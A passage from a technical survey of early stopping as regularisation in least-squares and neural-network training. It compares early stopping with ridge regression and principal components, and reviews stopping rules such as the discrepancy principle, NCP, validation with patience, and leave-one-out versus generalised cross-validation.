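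The expected error along a direction is a parabola in the filter factor, lowest at the ideal value. Gradient descent on the penalised loss, with steps that are not too large, moves every factor steadily from 0 to its ridge value. If the penalty is at least the ideal one, no factor passes the bottom of its parabola, so the error falls at every step and early stopping has no benefit. Without a penalty, directions with different singular values have different best stopping times, so any single stopping time leaves some error above the minimum.

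The two results are compatible. Wu and colleagues allow gradient descent to be worse by a constant, and in Stark and Steinberger's setting that constant is at most 1.22. In the simulation by Ali and colleagues, the loss that stopping cannot avoid was 0.36 per cent. Stark and Steinberger also note that their results fail if the signal lies along the leading singular direction, which is where saturation hurts ridge most. The disagreement is thus mainly about which signals to expect, and a result that holds only up to a constant cannot settle it when constants matter.

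In a problem of ordinary size, the best method may depend on the constants. For the original four-direction example, the next table compares each method's filter factors at its best setting with the ideal factor for each direction.

| σ_i² | Ideal | Stopping, t = 22 | Ridge, λ = 0.028 | Principal components |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 0.91 | 0.89 | 0.78 | 1 |
| 0.01 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.26 | 0 |
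| 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0 |
| Reconstruction error | 0.311 | 0.316 | 0.345 | 0.370 |

Early stopping has the lowest error because its curve happens to pass close to all four ideal values. Ridge fits too little of the second direction and too much of the third. Principal component regression ranks highest in theory but has the largest error here, 17 per cent above that of early stopping. Most of its loss comes from the third direction, where the ideal fit is a fifth of the least-squares value.

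Moving the signal changes the order:

| Signal | Stopping | Ridge | Principal components |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.316 | 0.345 | 0.370 |
| Coefficients in reverse order | 1.52 | 1.50 | 2.11 |
| Strongest direction only, coefficient 1 | 0.019 | 0.045 | 0.010 |
| Strongest direction only, coefficient 10 | 0.032 | 0.226 | 0.010 |

Each method performs best in at least one case. These results are consistent with the theorems, whose constants are large enough to allow one method to do 40 per cent worse than another. The large ratios appear only in the last two rows, where the signal ends abruptly.

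All these comparisons give each method its best possible setting, which nobody knows in practice. Richards, Dobriban and Rebeschini (2022), in *Comparing Classes of Estimators*, allowed each method only a finite number of settings and again assumed random coefficients with equal variance. They measured how much worse each method's best allowed setting performed than optimally tuned ridge. If the squared singular values decay slowly, as a power law with an exponent below 1, and the noise is weak, this gap can be smaller for gradient descent than for ridge by an arbitrarily large factor. If they decay faster, the gap can be smaller for ridge by an arbitrarily large factor.

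These ratios exaggerate the practical difference because they compare how far each method's error is above the ideal, not the total errors. If one method is 0.1 per cent above the ideal and the other 0.01 per cent, the ratio is ten. The ridge penalties in this comparison were also evenly spaced, which leaves few candidates near zero, where the ideal penalty lies when the noise is weak. The result mainly shows that a method's best error is a poor guide to how easily a short list of settings comes near it.

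### Computing cost

Each step of gradient descent takes about np multiplications, up to a small constant, for n measurements and p coefficients. Solving the ridge equations directly takes about np·min(n, p). As Stark and Steinberger point out, gradient descent therefore takes less computation if it needs fewer than min(n, p) steps. With 100,000 measurements and 10,000 coefficients, a step takes about a billion multiplications and a direct solution about ten trillion, so the two methods take equal computation at around 10,000 steps. If most entries of X are zero, as in tomography, each step takes far fewer multiplications.

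Choosing the penalty, threshold or stopping time adds computation. One run of gradient descent passes through every stopping time up to its last step, whereas a program that solves the ridge equations afresh for each of 100 penalties does the main computation 100 times. Stark and Steinberger avoid the search by estimating the noise variance and the size of the signal from the data, then computing the ideal penalty from the two. This takes about as much computation as a single ridge solution, but it relies on their assumption that the signal does not favour particular directions. When the matrix is small enough, a full singular value decomposition also avoids the repeated solutions. It takes a few times as much computation as one direct solution, and afterwards each new penalty, threshold or stopping time takes little extra work.

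For larger matrices, principal component regression needs an iterative method to find the leading singular directions. These methods converge slowly when the singular values on either side of the threshold are close together, which is also when a sharp threshold has its greatest advantage over smooth filters.

Gradient descent can also solve the ridge problem, but it needs more steps than early stopping. In the four-direction example with a step size of 1, early stopping needs 22 steps. With the best ridge penalty and a step size of 1/(σ_1² + λ), gradient descent needs about 160 steps to come within 1 per cent of the ridge value along the weakest direction.

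## Stopping rules based on the noise level and the training residual

Finding the best stopping time in the four-direction example, t = 22, required the true coefficients, which are unknown in practice, so a stopping rule has to work from the data. Most rules use the residual y − Xw_k, the vector of misfits whose squared length is the training error, because the solver already computes it at every step. Some also need the noise variance τ², which a photographer could estimate by taking several pictures of the same scene.

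### The discrepancy principle

Even the true coefficients do not fit the data exactly. They leave the residual y − Xw* = e, so a guess with a much shorter residual must have fitted some of the noise. Morozov's discrepancy principle stops at the first step k for which

‖y − Xw_k‖ ≤ sδ

where δ is an upper bound on the length of e and s is a safety factor above 1. For n measurements with noise variance τ², the usual choice is δ = τ√n. If the data vector y is itself no longer than sδ, the rule keeps the zero start. Nothing then distinguishes the data from noise and, as Clason puts it, "the best reconstruction is no reconstruction".

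Clason's lecture notes, revised in December 2026, prove that this rule works for gradient descent with a step size below 1/σ_1². As δ shrinks to zero, the guess that the rule keeps converges to the true coefficients, apart from any part of them that X maps to zero. This holds for every sequence of noise vectors within the bound, even if an adversary chooses them. The speed depends on where the signal lies. If w* = (XᵀX)^{ν/2}v for some vector v of limited length, the distance from the truth is at most a constant times

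δ^{ν/(ν+1)}

and no method has a better worst-case exponent. A larger ν means that more of the signal lies along directions with large singular values. With ν = 1, a hundredfold reduction in the noise lowers the bound tenfold.

The rule also cannot run for too long. It stops after at most

‖w*‖²/(η(s − 1)²δ²) + 1

steps, so halving the noise can quadruple the number of steps. The bound grows without limit as s approaches 1, which is one reason for having a safety factor.

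The safety factor should also stay below 2. Write R_k for the residual. One step of gradient descent changes the squared reconstruction error by

−2η‖R_k‖² + 2ηeᵀR_k + η²‖XᵀR_k‖²

For step sizes below 1/σ_1², the last term is less than η‖R_k‖². The middle term is at most 2ηδ‖R_k‖, so the total change is less than η‖R_k‖(2δ − ‖R_k‖). The error therefore falls as long as ‖R_k‖ exceeds 2δ, and a rule with s = 2 or more would stop while the guess was still improving.

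### Why the rule stops early

In the four-direction example, the noise has an expected squared length of 4 × 0.01 = 0.04. The expected squared residual under gradient flow falls to this value at t = 8.6. The reconstruction error at that time is 0.45, compared with 0.316 at the best time.

One cause is that the threshold is based on the residual of the true coefficients, which the solver never reaches. By the best stopping time, the solver has fitted part of the noise, so the residual no longer includes that part. At t = 22, the expected squared residual is 0.019, less than half the threshold.

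The other cause is that the residual reflects errors in the predictions, which change little when the coefficients are wrong along directions with small singular values. The approximation error falls to the level of the noise error at t = 10.5 in the predictions, but only at t = 27 in the coefficients, because much of the missing signal lies along one of these directions.

A wrong noise level moves the stopping time a long way. The next table uses s = 1 and expected residuals.

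| Assumed τ, relative to the true value | Stopping time | Reconstruction error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 98 | 0.63 |
| 0.7 | 21 | 0.32 |
| 1 | 8.6 | 0.45 |
| 1.5 | 2.7 | 0.85 |
| 2 | 1.45 | 1.06 |

Understating the noise by 30 per cent gives almost the best result here because it happens to cancel the rule's tendency to stop early. Understating it further can prevent the rule from stopping the iteration at all when there are more measurements than unknowns, because the residual never falls below the part of the noise that no guess can fit. In the earlier tomography problem, with 23,040 measurements and 16,384 unknowns, the residual levels off at about 54 per cent of the length of the noise, so the iteration would run to convergence if the assumed τ were below 54 per cent of the true value.

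Hansen, Jørgensen and Rasmussen (2021), in *Stopping Rules for Algebraic Iterative Reconstruction Methods in Computed Tomography*, correct the threshold for the noise that the solver has already fitted. Their rule stops when

‖y − Xw_k‖ ≤ sτ√(n − d_k)

where d_k is the sum of the filter factors, the effective number of fitted directions. As the solver fits more directions, the threshold falls. In the four-direction example with s = 1, the corrected rule stops just after t = 22, although so close a match is partly luck. In two tomography tests with images of 64 by 64 pixels, one with more measurements than unknowns and one with fewer, the corrected rule stopped close to the best step, while the uncorrected one stopped much too early.

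The correction requires d_k, and calculating it exactly requires the singular values. Estimating it takes less computation: run the solver a second time, with the data set to zero and a random starting guess z whose entries are independent standard normal variables. After k steps this run has shrunk z to a vector z_k, and the expected value of the inner product zᵀz_k is the number of unknowns minus d_k. The second run doubles the work and makes the stopping point somewhat random. With ten different random vectors, Hansen and colleagues obtained stopping steps from 3,100 to 7,000, eight of them below 4,200, compared with 3,846 for the exact value of d_k.

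### Rules that need no noise level

When the noise level is unknown, as it is for many real scans, one can look at the pattern of the residual instead of its length. Early in the run, the residual still contains signal that the solver has not fitted, so neighbouring entries tend to be alike. Once the solver has fitted the signal, the residual looks like white noise, which has equal power at all frequencies on average. If the solver continues, it removes some frequencies of the noise from the residual, which then looks less like white noise.

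The normalised cumulative periodogram (NCP) measures how closely the residual resembles white noise. It is the running sum of the squared magnitudes of the residual's Fourier coefficients, from the lowest frequency to the highest, as a fraction of their total. For white noise, the curve is roughly a straight line from 0 to 1. The curve rises steeply at first if slow variation dominates the residual, and rises late if rapid variation dominates. The rule stops at the iteration whose curve is closest to the straight line.

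In tomography the scanner records a separate projection at each angle, so Hansen and colleagues compute one curve for the residual of each projection and average the curves' distances from the line. They note that this average sometimes zigzags slightly from step to step, so it may need smoothing before one looks for the minimum. The method takes little extra computation and needs neither τ nor d_k. It assumes white noise, so it would be unreliable if the detector spread each error over neighbouring pixels.

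The L-curve is a plot of the length of the guess against the length of the residual, both on logarithmic scales. At first the residual shrinks quickly while the guess grows moderately. Later the residual barely changes, but the guess grows quickly as magnified noise enters it. The plot often looks roughly like the letter L, and the rule picks the corner. One way to locate the corner is to minimise the product

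‖w_k‖ ‖y − Xw_k‖

Minimizing this product can give a poor stopping point when the solver can interpolate the data. The four-direction example has as many measurements as unknowns, so the residual and the product both shrink to zero. The minimum then lies at convergence, where the reconstruction error is 11.11. With four more measurements that contained only noise, the product, computed from expected squared lengths, would have a minimum near t = 12, where the error is 0.37. The product is also small at the start, when the guess is close to zero, so one has to ignore that part of the run.

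Clason lists two related rules. For gradient descent, the Hanke–Raus rule chooses the iteration k that minimises √k times the length of the residual. The quasi-optimality principle chooses, from a series of stopping points, the one where moving to the next changes the guess least.

### The comparison in tomography

Hansen and colleagues tested four stopping rules on simulated scans of oil and water separating in a piece of North Sea chalk. The rules were the corrected noise-level rule, the NCP rule, and two that estimate the prediction error, unbiased predictive risk estimation (UPRE) and generalised cross-validation (GCV). The nine data sets combined 360, 120 or 45 projections with noise of 0.25, 1 or 5 per cent. The solver, a gradient-descent variant called SIRT, ran for 1,000 steps on each data set.

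| Rule | Needs τ | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Corrected noise level | Yes | Generally good |
| UPRE | Yes | Generally good |
| GCV | No | Good at 1 and 5 per cent noise, too many steps at 0.25 per cent |
| NCP | No | Good at all three noise levels |

With 360 projections and 1 per cent noise, the reconstruction error was lowest after 157 steps, and the NCP rule stopped at step 189. The two images looked very similar, though the second was slightly noisier. After 1,000 steps the noise was clearly visible. In a separate test with a 256-by-256-pixel image and 180 projections, the NCP rule stopped at step 179 instead of 497. Stopping early reduced accuracy only a little, because the image and its error changed only slightly between steps 150 and 700.

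The flat error curve of gradient descent makes this an easier test for stopping rules than one with conjugate gradients would be. The data were also all simulated, with noise that imitated the random count of X-ray photons. This noise was not exactly white, but it had none of the systematic errors of a real scanner.

### Bakushinskii's theorem

The success of the NCP rule seems to conflict with a theorem that Bakushinskii published in 1985. According to the theorem, no rule can guarantee convergence in the worst case for an ill-posed problem without using the noise level. A problem is ill-posed if arbitrarily small changes in the data can cause large changes in the exact solution.

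In the two-pixel camera, readings of 8.5 and 7.5 could be a noisy measurement of a scene with brightnesses of 10 and 6, or a noise-free measurement of one with brightnesses of 13 and 3. A rule that uses only the readings returns the same guess in both cases. Someone would choose 13 and 3 if they knew that there was no noise, but not if they knew that each reading could be off by 0.3.

Clason gives the full proof, which is by contradiction. Suppose that such a rule did guarantee convergence. Given exact data, it must return the exact solution, because the same data are possible at every noise level, however small. Take a sequence of exact data vectors y_1, y_2, … that approaches another exact data vector y. The rule returns the exact solution for each vector in the sequence. But these vectors are also noisy versions of y whose noise shrinks to zero, so the rule's answers must approach the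 exact solution for y. Small changes in exact data would therefore cause only small changes in the exact solution, and the problem would not be ill-posed.

With a finite number of pixels, exact solutions always depend continuously on the data, so the theorem does not strictly apply. But any guarantee for such a rule then depends on the number of pixels and gets worse on finer grids.

These rules work in practice because the proof relies on noise that looks like data from a real scene. A blur turns every scene into a smooth picture, so the noise would have to be smooth too. Random noise is not smooth, so in a large problem that satisfies the discrete Picard condition, the data in the weakest directions are almost entirely noise. Clason points out that a whole class of rules that don't use the noise level does converge if one excludes noisy data that could have come from an exact solution.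 In effect, these rules estimate the noise level from the residual, but the two-pixel camera has no spare directions for such an estimate.

### Stopping times that do not depend on the measurements

Some stopping times need the noise level but not the measurements y. Suppose one knows the singular values, the noise variance τ² and an upper bound B on ‖w*‖². Under gradient flow, the approximation error in the training predictions at time t is at most

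B/(2et)

where e is here the base of the natural logarithm, because σ²exp(−2tσ²) is never larger than 1/(2et). The noise error in the predictions is τ²Σ(1 − exp(−tσ_i²))². The bound falls and the noise error grows, so one can stop where they meet. In the four-direction example with B = 2.26, the true value of ‖w*‖², they meet at about t = 22.5.

Raskutti, Wainwright and Yu devised a rule of this type for kernel regression, where the eigenvalues of the kernel matrix take the place of the σ_i². For target functions of limited size, they compute the stopping time from those eigenvalues and the noise variance. Blanchard, Hoffmann and Reiß (2017), in *Early stopping for statistical inverse problems via truncated SVD estimation*, note that the stopping time depends on the data only because the distribution of the inputs is unknown, and would otherwise be fixed in advance.

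A fixed time cannot take advantage of an easy signal. Suppose that all the signal in the four-direction example lies along the strongest direction, with a coefficient of 1. The calculation with B = 1 gives t = 12.2 and an error of 0.074, about four times the lowest possible error of 0.019. The residual shrinks quickly, so the discrepancy principle stops at t = 2.1, with an error of 0.026.

### What a running rule cannot know

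With the discrepancy principle, the decision whether to stop at each step uses only the results up to that step. Computing later steps first would remove one of the main benefits of early stopping, which is to save computation. Blanchard, Hoffmann and Reiß worked out what is lost by deciding without the later steps when the noise is random.

Principal component regression can add one singular direction at a time, from the strongest to the weakest. A stopping rule that uses only the coordinates found so far cannot adapt to the signal. If it stops promptly for a signal that ends after 30 directions, it must stop there just as often for a signal that has the same first coordinates and a large component further on.

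The residual helps because its length depends on all the remaining directions together. For this filter, the threshold nτ² is also well placed, because the expected squared residual crosses it where the approximation error and the noise error in the predictions are equal. But the squared length of the noise varies between draws with a standard deviation of √(2n)τ², and a rule based on the residual cannot detect anything much smaller than that.

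Blanchard and colleagues simulate a setting with n = 10,000 directions, σ_i = i^{−1/2} and τ = 0.01. The squared length of the noise has mean 1 and standard deviation 0.014, and each extra direction of pure noise lowers the squared residual by only 0.0001 on average. If the signal ends after 30 directions and the squared length of the noise is one standard deviation above its mean, the rule continues to about direction 141. The expected noise error there is about 1.0, compared with 0.05 at direction 30.

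The rule can also make the opposite mistake and stop too early. Adding a coefficient of 1.2 along direction 100 raises the squared residual by 0.0144, about one standard deviation, so in roughly one run out of five the rule still stops by direction 30 and misses the coefficient. Leaving it out causes an error of 1.44, while the noise error from fitting the first 100 directions would be about 0.5. The coefficient would be obvious if direction 100 were examined separately, because the data coordinate there is 12 times the standard deviation of the noise.

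Blanchard and colleagues proved that this limit applies to every rule that uses only the coordinates found so far and the residual. If the best stopping point lies well before √n directions, no such rule can always come within a constant factor of it. They also proved that the discrepancy principle does come within a constant factor when the best point is at √n directions or later, provided the singular values decay as a power law. If they decay exponentially, the guarantee fails because stopping √n directions too late magnifies the noise far more.

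Their remedy is to always compute a minimum number of directions, somewhat more than √n. If the residual is below the threshold by then, they choose among the guesses computed so far using a standard criterion that estimates the error. Otherwise the run continues until the residual reaches the threshold. This procedure comes within a constant factor of the best stopping point for every signal. In 1,000 simulated runs with a minimum of 329 directions, it went past the minimum only 6 times for a very smooth signal, whose best stopping point was at 43 directions, and every time for a rough signal, whose best stopping point was at 1,331. It was about 30 times faster than applying the criterion to all 10,000 directions, even with the singular value decomposition already available.

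### Gradient descent with random noise

The theory is less complete for gradient descent. Blanchard, Hoffmann and Reiß (2016) proved in *Optimal adaptation for early stopping in statistical inverse problems* that the discrepancy principle comes within a constant factor of the best reconstruction error under two main conditions. The solver must have run long enough for the noise error in the predictions to reach about √n τ², and the approximation and noise errors must become equal in the predictions no later than in the coefficients.

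The second condition can fail when nearly all the signal lies along a few strong directions. The approximation error is then almost the same in the predictions as in the coefficients, but the noise error is much larger in the coefficients. The residual does not reflect this difference, so the rule may stop later and later relative to the best time as the noise level shrinks. Blanchard and colleagues regard this loss as unavoidable for rules based on the residual. The loss occurs for individual signals, but over standard classes of smooth signals the rule still achieves the best possible worst-case rate within the range where the first condition holds.

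The simulations used the same 10,000 directions and three signals. The rule usually stopped too early for all three. For the rough signal, it stopped after about half of the 1,185 steps needed for the two parts of the reconstruction error to become equal, but lost little accuracy because the error curve is flat before that point. In further tests, the root-mean-square error was rarely more than twice the lowest possible value. Results varied most for a very smooth signal, for which the right time was only 29 steps. The paper suggests always running 51 steps in this setting, the number needed to meet the first condition, and using another method to choose among those guesses if the rule stops there.

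The theory also shows how accurately one must know the noise level τ. The threshold may differ from nτ² by a multiple of √n τ², which is 1 per cent of nτ² for 10,000 measurements. Overstating τ by 5 per cent raises the threshold by about 1,000τ², ten times √n τ². Larger problems therefore require a more precise estimate of τ, but they also provide more data for estimating it. With 5,000 directions that contain only noise, the estimate of τ² has a standard error of 2 per cent, which is of the same order as the 1 per cent tolerance.

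These results differ from the guarantee for worst-case noise because random noise does not concentrate along the most harmful direction. Its total length grows with the number of measurements, but independent errors partly cancel. The theory for random noise therefore does not require a safety factor above 1, and in the simulations a slightly lower threshold gave much better results.

*A Probabilistic Oracle Inequality and Quantification of Uncertainty* (2022) handles random noise differently, with a modified discrepancy principle that takes a maximum over a range of candidate levels instead of using a single comparison. It compares estimates by their predictions, where the noise is easier to control than in the coefficients. The paper suggests running the ordinary sequential rule first to limit how many levels the modified rule must examine.

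### Conjugate gradients

The discrepancy principle works the same way for conjugate gradients, but each step changes the residual much more. In the earlier run of CGLS on the four-direction example, the squared noise was exactly 0.04, and the training error was 0.17, 0.028 and 0.008 after the first three steps. The rule stops at step 2, which has the lowest reconstruction error, 0.24. Assuming half the true τ would lower the threshold to 0.01, and the rule would stop at step 3, where the reconstruction error is 1.33.

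The statistical theory is harder for conjugate gradients because the filter depends on the noise. The rule is meant to stop the iteration when approximation error and noise error balance. That time is fixed for gradient descent but changes with each draw of the noise for conjugate gradients. Hucker and Reiß handle this by interpolating between the steps, so that the residual shrinks continuously and can meet the threshold exactly. They show that stopping by the residual gives predictions close to those at the random balancing time. The gap between the two contains an extra term that grows as the square root of the logarithm of the dimension, slowly enough for the rule to keep the optimal error rate.

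## Stopping rules that estimate the test error

The discrepancy principle and related rules are based on how well a guess fits the data used to compute it. When the goal is prediction, one can instead estimate the test error at each step and keep the guess with the lowest estimate. The simplest form of this approach needs neither the noise level nor the singular values, so it also works for neural networks.

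### Held-out validation

The simplest estimate of the test error uses data that the solver never fits. *Automatic Early Stopping Using Cross Validation* (Prechelt, 1998) describes the textbook procedure, which holds out perhaps a third of the examples as a validation set and trains on the rest. Every few epochs (passes through the training data), it computes the average error on the validation set. It stops training as soon as this error rises and returns the guess from the previous check.

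For any single guess, the validation error is an unbiased but noisy estimate of the test error. If the prediction errors are roughly normal, the average squared error has a standard error of about 14 per cent of its value over 100 held-out examples, and about 1.4 per cent over 10,000. Comparisons between steps are more precise because every guess is tested on the same examples, so much of the noise cancels.

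Validation is less useful when the goal is to recover the coefficients. In the four-direction example, the reconstruction error doubles between t = 22 and t = 100. If new measurements resemble the old ones, the test error per measurement rises only from 0.0153 to 0.0161 over the same iterations, because most of the test error comes from noise in the new measurements. This difference exceeds its standard error only with roughly a hundred or more held-out measurements.

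Holding out data also leaves less for training. Amari, Murata and colleagues, in *Statistical Theory of Overtraining* (1995), calculated this cost for models with p parameters and a much larger number n of examples. If a fraction r of the examples goes into the validation set, the expected loss above the unavoidable minimum is

(2p − 1)/(4(1 − r)n) + 1/(4rn)

The first term grows as the training set shrinks, and the second grows as the validation set shrinks. For large p, the best fraction to hold out is about 1/√(2p), or 7 per cent for 100 parameters. Even then, the excess loss is 14 per cent higher than after training to convergence on all the data. Holding out a third makes it 51 per cent higher.

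When there are many examples per parameter, stopping at the best iteration would reduce the test error only about as much as removing half a parameter. All the parameters are worth fitting completely, and the solver approaches its final solution almost along a straight line, so stopping early can correct the error in only one of the p dimensions. In simulations with a 108-parameter network, training to convergence on all the data worked best when there were more than about 30 examples per parameter. With fewer, validation-based stopping reduced the error considerably.

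In *Early Stopping*, Prechelt recommends finding a reasonable stopping time and then retraining from scratch on all the data, including the held-out part. The best stopping time changes slightly with the extra data. In the four-direction example with a step size of 1/σ_1², 50% more measurements would raise the best number of steps from 22 to about 28. Stopping at 22 anyway does little harm, because the error curve is flat there.

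### Patience

Stopping at the first rise works badly because real validation curves are bumpy. Prechelt shows a curve for a small network trained to classify glass, with 16 local minima before severe overfitting begins near epoch 400. The lowest is at epoch 205, but its error is only 1.1 per cent below that of a minimum at epoch 45. Noise in the validation set causes some of these bumps, but even the exact error of a linear model may have several minima.

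The usual remedy, called patience, is to stop after a set number of checks without a new lowest validation error and return the best checkpoint, which is the copy of the coefficients saved at the step with the lowest error. This requires storing only one extra copy. Patience misses a lower minimum if the error takes more than the set number of checks to fall below its previous low.

Prechelt compared 14 stopping criteria of three kinds. The first kind stopped training when the validation error exceeded its lowest value so far by a set percentage. The second stopped training after a set number of successive rises in the validation error, measured every five epochs. The third divided the percentage rise by a measure of how fast the training error was still changing, so that training could continue through a rise while progress was rapid. All returned the best checkpoint found before stopping.

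The tests comprised 1,296 training runs of networks with one or two small hidden layers, on 12 problems with 214 to 7,200 examples each. The table gives training time and test error relative to those of the criterion that stops at a 2 per cent rise. The last column gives the share of runs in which a criterion found the lowest validation error of all 14 criteria.

| Stop after | Training time | Test error | Found the lowest |
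|---|---|---|---|
| 2 successive rises | 0.77 | 1.024 | 59% |
| 2 per cent rise | 1.00 | 1.000 | 72% |
| 4 successive rises | 1.57 | 0.997 | 67% |
| 5 per cent rise | 2.01 | 0.991 | 77% |
| 8 successive rises | 3.26 | 0.988 | 76% |
| Rise-to-progress ratio above 3 | 3.10 | 0.988 | 80% |

The slowest criteria gave a test error about 4 per cent lower than the fastest one, but training took about four times as long. Much of the extra time came after the best checkpoint. With the ratio criterion in the last row, training ran on average for about three times as long as it took to reach the checkpoint that was returned. Prechelt advised using a fast criterion unless such small improvements were worth the extra time. These numbers come from small networks and one training algorithm, so the trade-off may be quite different for a modern network.

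### Choosing a checkpoint and ending a run

In classification, one also has to choose what to measure on the validation set. For networks, the training loss is usually a smooth function such as cross-entropy (minus the logarithm of the probability given to the correct class), but the user may care about a different score, such as accuracy.

Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026), in *Don't stop me now*, compared validation criteria in two settings. In one, training ran to a fixed limit and the criterion then chose among all the checkpoints. In the other, the criterion also ended training after 20 epochs without improvement. They trained networks with one hidden layer on 26 tabular datasets, and ResNet-50, a much deeper network, on the image datasets CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet. The training losses were cross-entropy, its variant PolyLoss, and C-Loss, which limits the influence of outliers. The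 target scores were accuracy, macro-F1 (which gives every class equal weight) and the Matthews correlation coefficient.

The next table shows how far the chosen checkpoint's test score fell below the best test score in the full run. It gives the 95th percentile of this gap, in per cent, for the tabular datasets with cross-entropy training, and compares validation cross-entropy with the target score itself as the criterion for choosing the checkpoint.

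| Target score | Full run, by loss | Full run, by score | Patience, by loss | Patience, by score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 12.5 | 10.4 | 17.1 | 19.8 |
| Macro-F1 | 31.2 | 17.1 | 33.5 | 43.4 |
| Matthews correlation | 16.5 | 10.7 | 18.5 | 32.4 |

The target score is the better criterion for choosing among the checkpoints of a finished run, but the worse one for ending a run.

A likely reason is that these scores change in jumps. The smallest datasets left about 135 examples for validation, so accuracy could change only in steps of 0.74 percentage points. Accuracy can stay the same for 20 epochs while the network gives ever higher probabilities to the correct classes, and training then ends because a tie does not count as an improvement. In a finished run, the plateau does no harm because later, better checkpoints are available. Cross-entropy changes whenever the probabilities of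 the correct classes do, so it better indicates whether the network is still improving, even if its lowest value does not coincide with the highest accuracy.

The patience of 20 epochs was very short for tabular runs of up to 20,000 epochs. Longer patience would bring the two settings closer, and they would be identical if patience equaled the length of the run. The gap also overstates the avoidable loss, because the best test score is chosen with hindsight and partly reflects luck.

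No criterion was best in every case. For image networks trained with cross-entropy, adding patience changed the gaps very little. For those trained with C-Loss, when macro-F1 was both criterion and target, the gap was 3.7 per cent after a full run and 97 per cent with patience, so some runs must have ended before the network had learned much. One compromise is to use the loss to decide when to stop training and the target score to choose the checkpoint. Apicella and colleagues suggest studying such rules but did not test them.

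### Calibration and discrimination

*Rethinking Early Stopping* (Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2025) traces another weakness of validation cross-entropy to two kinds of error. Suppose a classifier is 99 per cent confident in every prediction but correct only 90 per cent of the time. With two classes, its average cross-entropy is 0.470. Lowering its stated confidence to 90 per cent reduces the loss to 0.325 without changing any of its decisions. The difference of 0.145 is calibration error, which can be removed by adjusting the probabilities. The remaining 0.325 is refinement error, which depends on how well the classifier distinguishes the classes.

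The two errors often reach their minima at different epochs. Once a network separates the training classes well, it can keep reducing the training loss by becoming more confident. It then becomes overconfident on new examples, even though it may still be getting better at telling the classes apart. The epoch with the lowest validation loss is a compromise between the two minima.

Calibration is easy to correct after training, so Berta and colleagues choose the epoch by refinement error alone. At each epoch they apply temperature scaling, which multiplies all the log-probabilities by one number and rescales the resulting probabilities to add up to 1. They pick the number that minimises the validation loss and keep the epoch where the validation loss after scaling is lowest.

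They trained two image networks for 300 epochs, ten times on each of three datasets. On CIFAR-100, choosing the epoch this way lowered the test loss from 1.015 to 0.983 for one network and from 0.798 to 0.771 for the other, with almost no change in accuracy. Both methods used temperature scaling, so the improvement of about 3 per cent comes from the choice of epoch. On CIFAR-10, the smaller network's accuracy also rose, from 94.6 to 95.1 per cent. On the dataset of house numbers, its loss hardly changed. On tabular data, the method helped on most datasets with at least 10,000 examples, but the results on smaller datasets were less clear.

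A linear classifier illustrates why the minima differ. The direction of its coefficient vector determines how well it separates the classes, and the length determines how confident its predictions are. Training changes both at once, whereas temperature scaling changes only the length. For logistic regression with a ridge penalty, Berta and colleagues showed that the two errors reach their minima at different penalty strengths.

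### Leave-one-out and generalised cross-validation

When data are scarce, one can use every measurement for both training and validation. Leave-one-out cross-validation runs the solver n times, each time without one measurement, and predicts the missing one. If w_k^(−j) is the guess after k steps without measurement j, the estimated test error is

(1/n) Σ_j (y_j − x_jᵀw_k^(−j))²

Leave-one-out cross-validation fits each run to all but one of the n measurements, so it loses almost no data, but it takes about n times as long as a single run. Splitting the data into five or ten parts and leaving out one part at a time takes far less computation. When there are about as many features as measurements, though, leaving out a fifth or a tenth of the data can noticeably bias the estimate of the test error.

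Generalised cross-validation needs only one run. It divides the average training error by a correction for the flexibility of the fit:

GCV(k) = (‖y − Xw_k‖²/n) / (1 − d_k/n)²

Here d_k is again the effective number of fitted directions. As the solver fits more directions, the training error falls, but the denominator also falls, so the estimate can rise. In the four-direction example, if we use the expected training error, GCV and the prediction error are both lowest near t = 24.

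This success does not extend to large problems with many features. Patil and colleagues studied gradient descent with small steps on independent, normally distributed features of equal variance. They proved that as n and the number of features grow in proportion, GCV fails to approach the test error at almost every stopping time, whatever the ratio of features to measurements.

The failure is worst when features outnumber measurements. The solver can then fit the measurements exactly, so the training error and the denominator of GCV both shrink to zero. Late in the run, only the slowest-converging direction still has a noticeable misfit. If y_r is the data's coordinate along that direction, GCV approaches n y_r², which grows with the number of measurements even though the test error does not.

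Patil and colleagues ran an experiment with 3,000 measurements, 6,000 features, a coefficient vector of length 5 and a noise variance of 1. For these settings, the limit of GCV is about 9,400 on average, while the test error at convergence is about 14.5. In the experiment, GCV was far from the true test error, but leave-one-out cross-validation stayed accurate along the whole path.

They also proved that the largest error in the leave-one-out estimate at any step shrinks to zero as the data grow, so stopping where the estimate is lowest gives nearly the lowest test error on the path. The theorem allows a nonlinear true relationship and correlated features, but it requires that the features and noise not have heavy tails and that the number of steps grow somewhat more slowly than n. The individual leave-one-out errors can also be used to construct prediction intervals. In a simulation with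 2,500 measurements and 5,000 features, these intervals had close to their intended coverage along the whole path, even with heavy-tailed noise, which the theorem excludes.

### Why the ridge shortcut fails

GCV does work for ridge regression in similar large problems, because ridge has an exact shortcut for leave-one-out. Let h_jj be the amount by which the j-th fitted value changes when y_j rises by one unit. The leave-one-out misfit is then

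(y_j − x_jᵀw)/(1 − h_jj)

where w is the ridge solution on all the data. GCV replaces each h_jj with their average, d/n.

To derive the shortcut, fit ridge without measurement j and call its prediction for the missing value q. Now add measurement j back with the value q instead of y_j. The added point has no misfit, so the ridge solution stays the same. This solution is also what ridge gives on the full data when q replaces y_j, and that replacement changes the j-th fitted value by h_jj(q − y_j). Therefore

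q = x_jᵀw + h_jj(q − y_j)

and rearranging gives the formula.

With gradient descent, the added point has no misfit at step k, but it does at earlier steps. For example, the starting guess is zero, so the initial misfit is q, and the added point changes the first step and every later one.

A small example with two measurements of a single number, 1 and 0, shows the error. One gradient descent step of size 0.25 from zero gives an estimate of 0.25. Since h_jj is also 0.25, the shortcut gives a leave-one-out misfit of −0.33 for the second measurement. Refitting without that measurement gives −0.25.

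Another explanation is that gradient flow is equivalent to a kind of ridge regression whose penalty depends on the singular values of X. Removing a row of X therefore changes the penalty as well as the data, whereas the ordinary ridge penalty stays the same.

Patil and colleagues found a faster way to compute exact leave-one-out predictions for gradient descent, by updating the added value at every step to match the current leave-one-out prediction. With about as many features as measurements, k steps take on the order of n³ + n²k + nk² operations, compared with n³k for n separate runs. For 3,000 measurements and 3,000 steps, that is about a thousandth as many operations, ignoring constant factors. The method is still impractical for very large data because it requires a decomposition of X that takes longer than solving the original least-squares problem.

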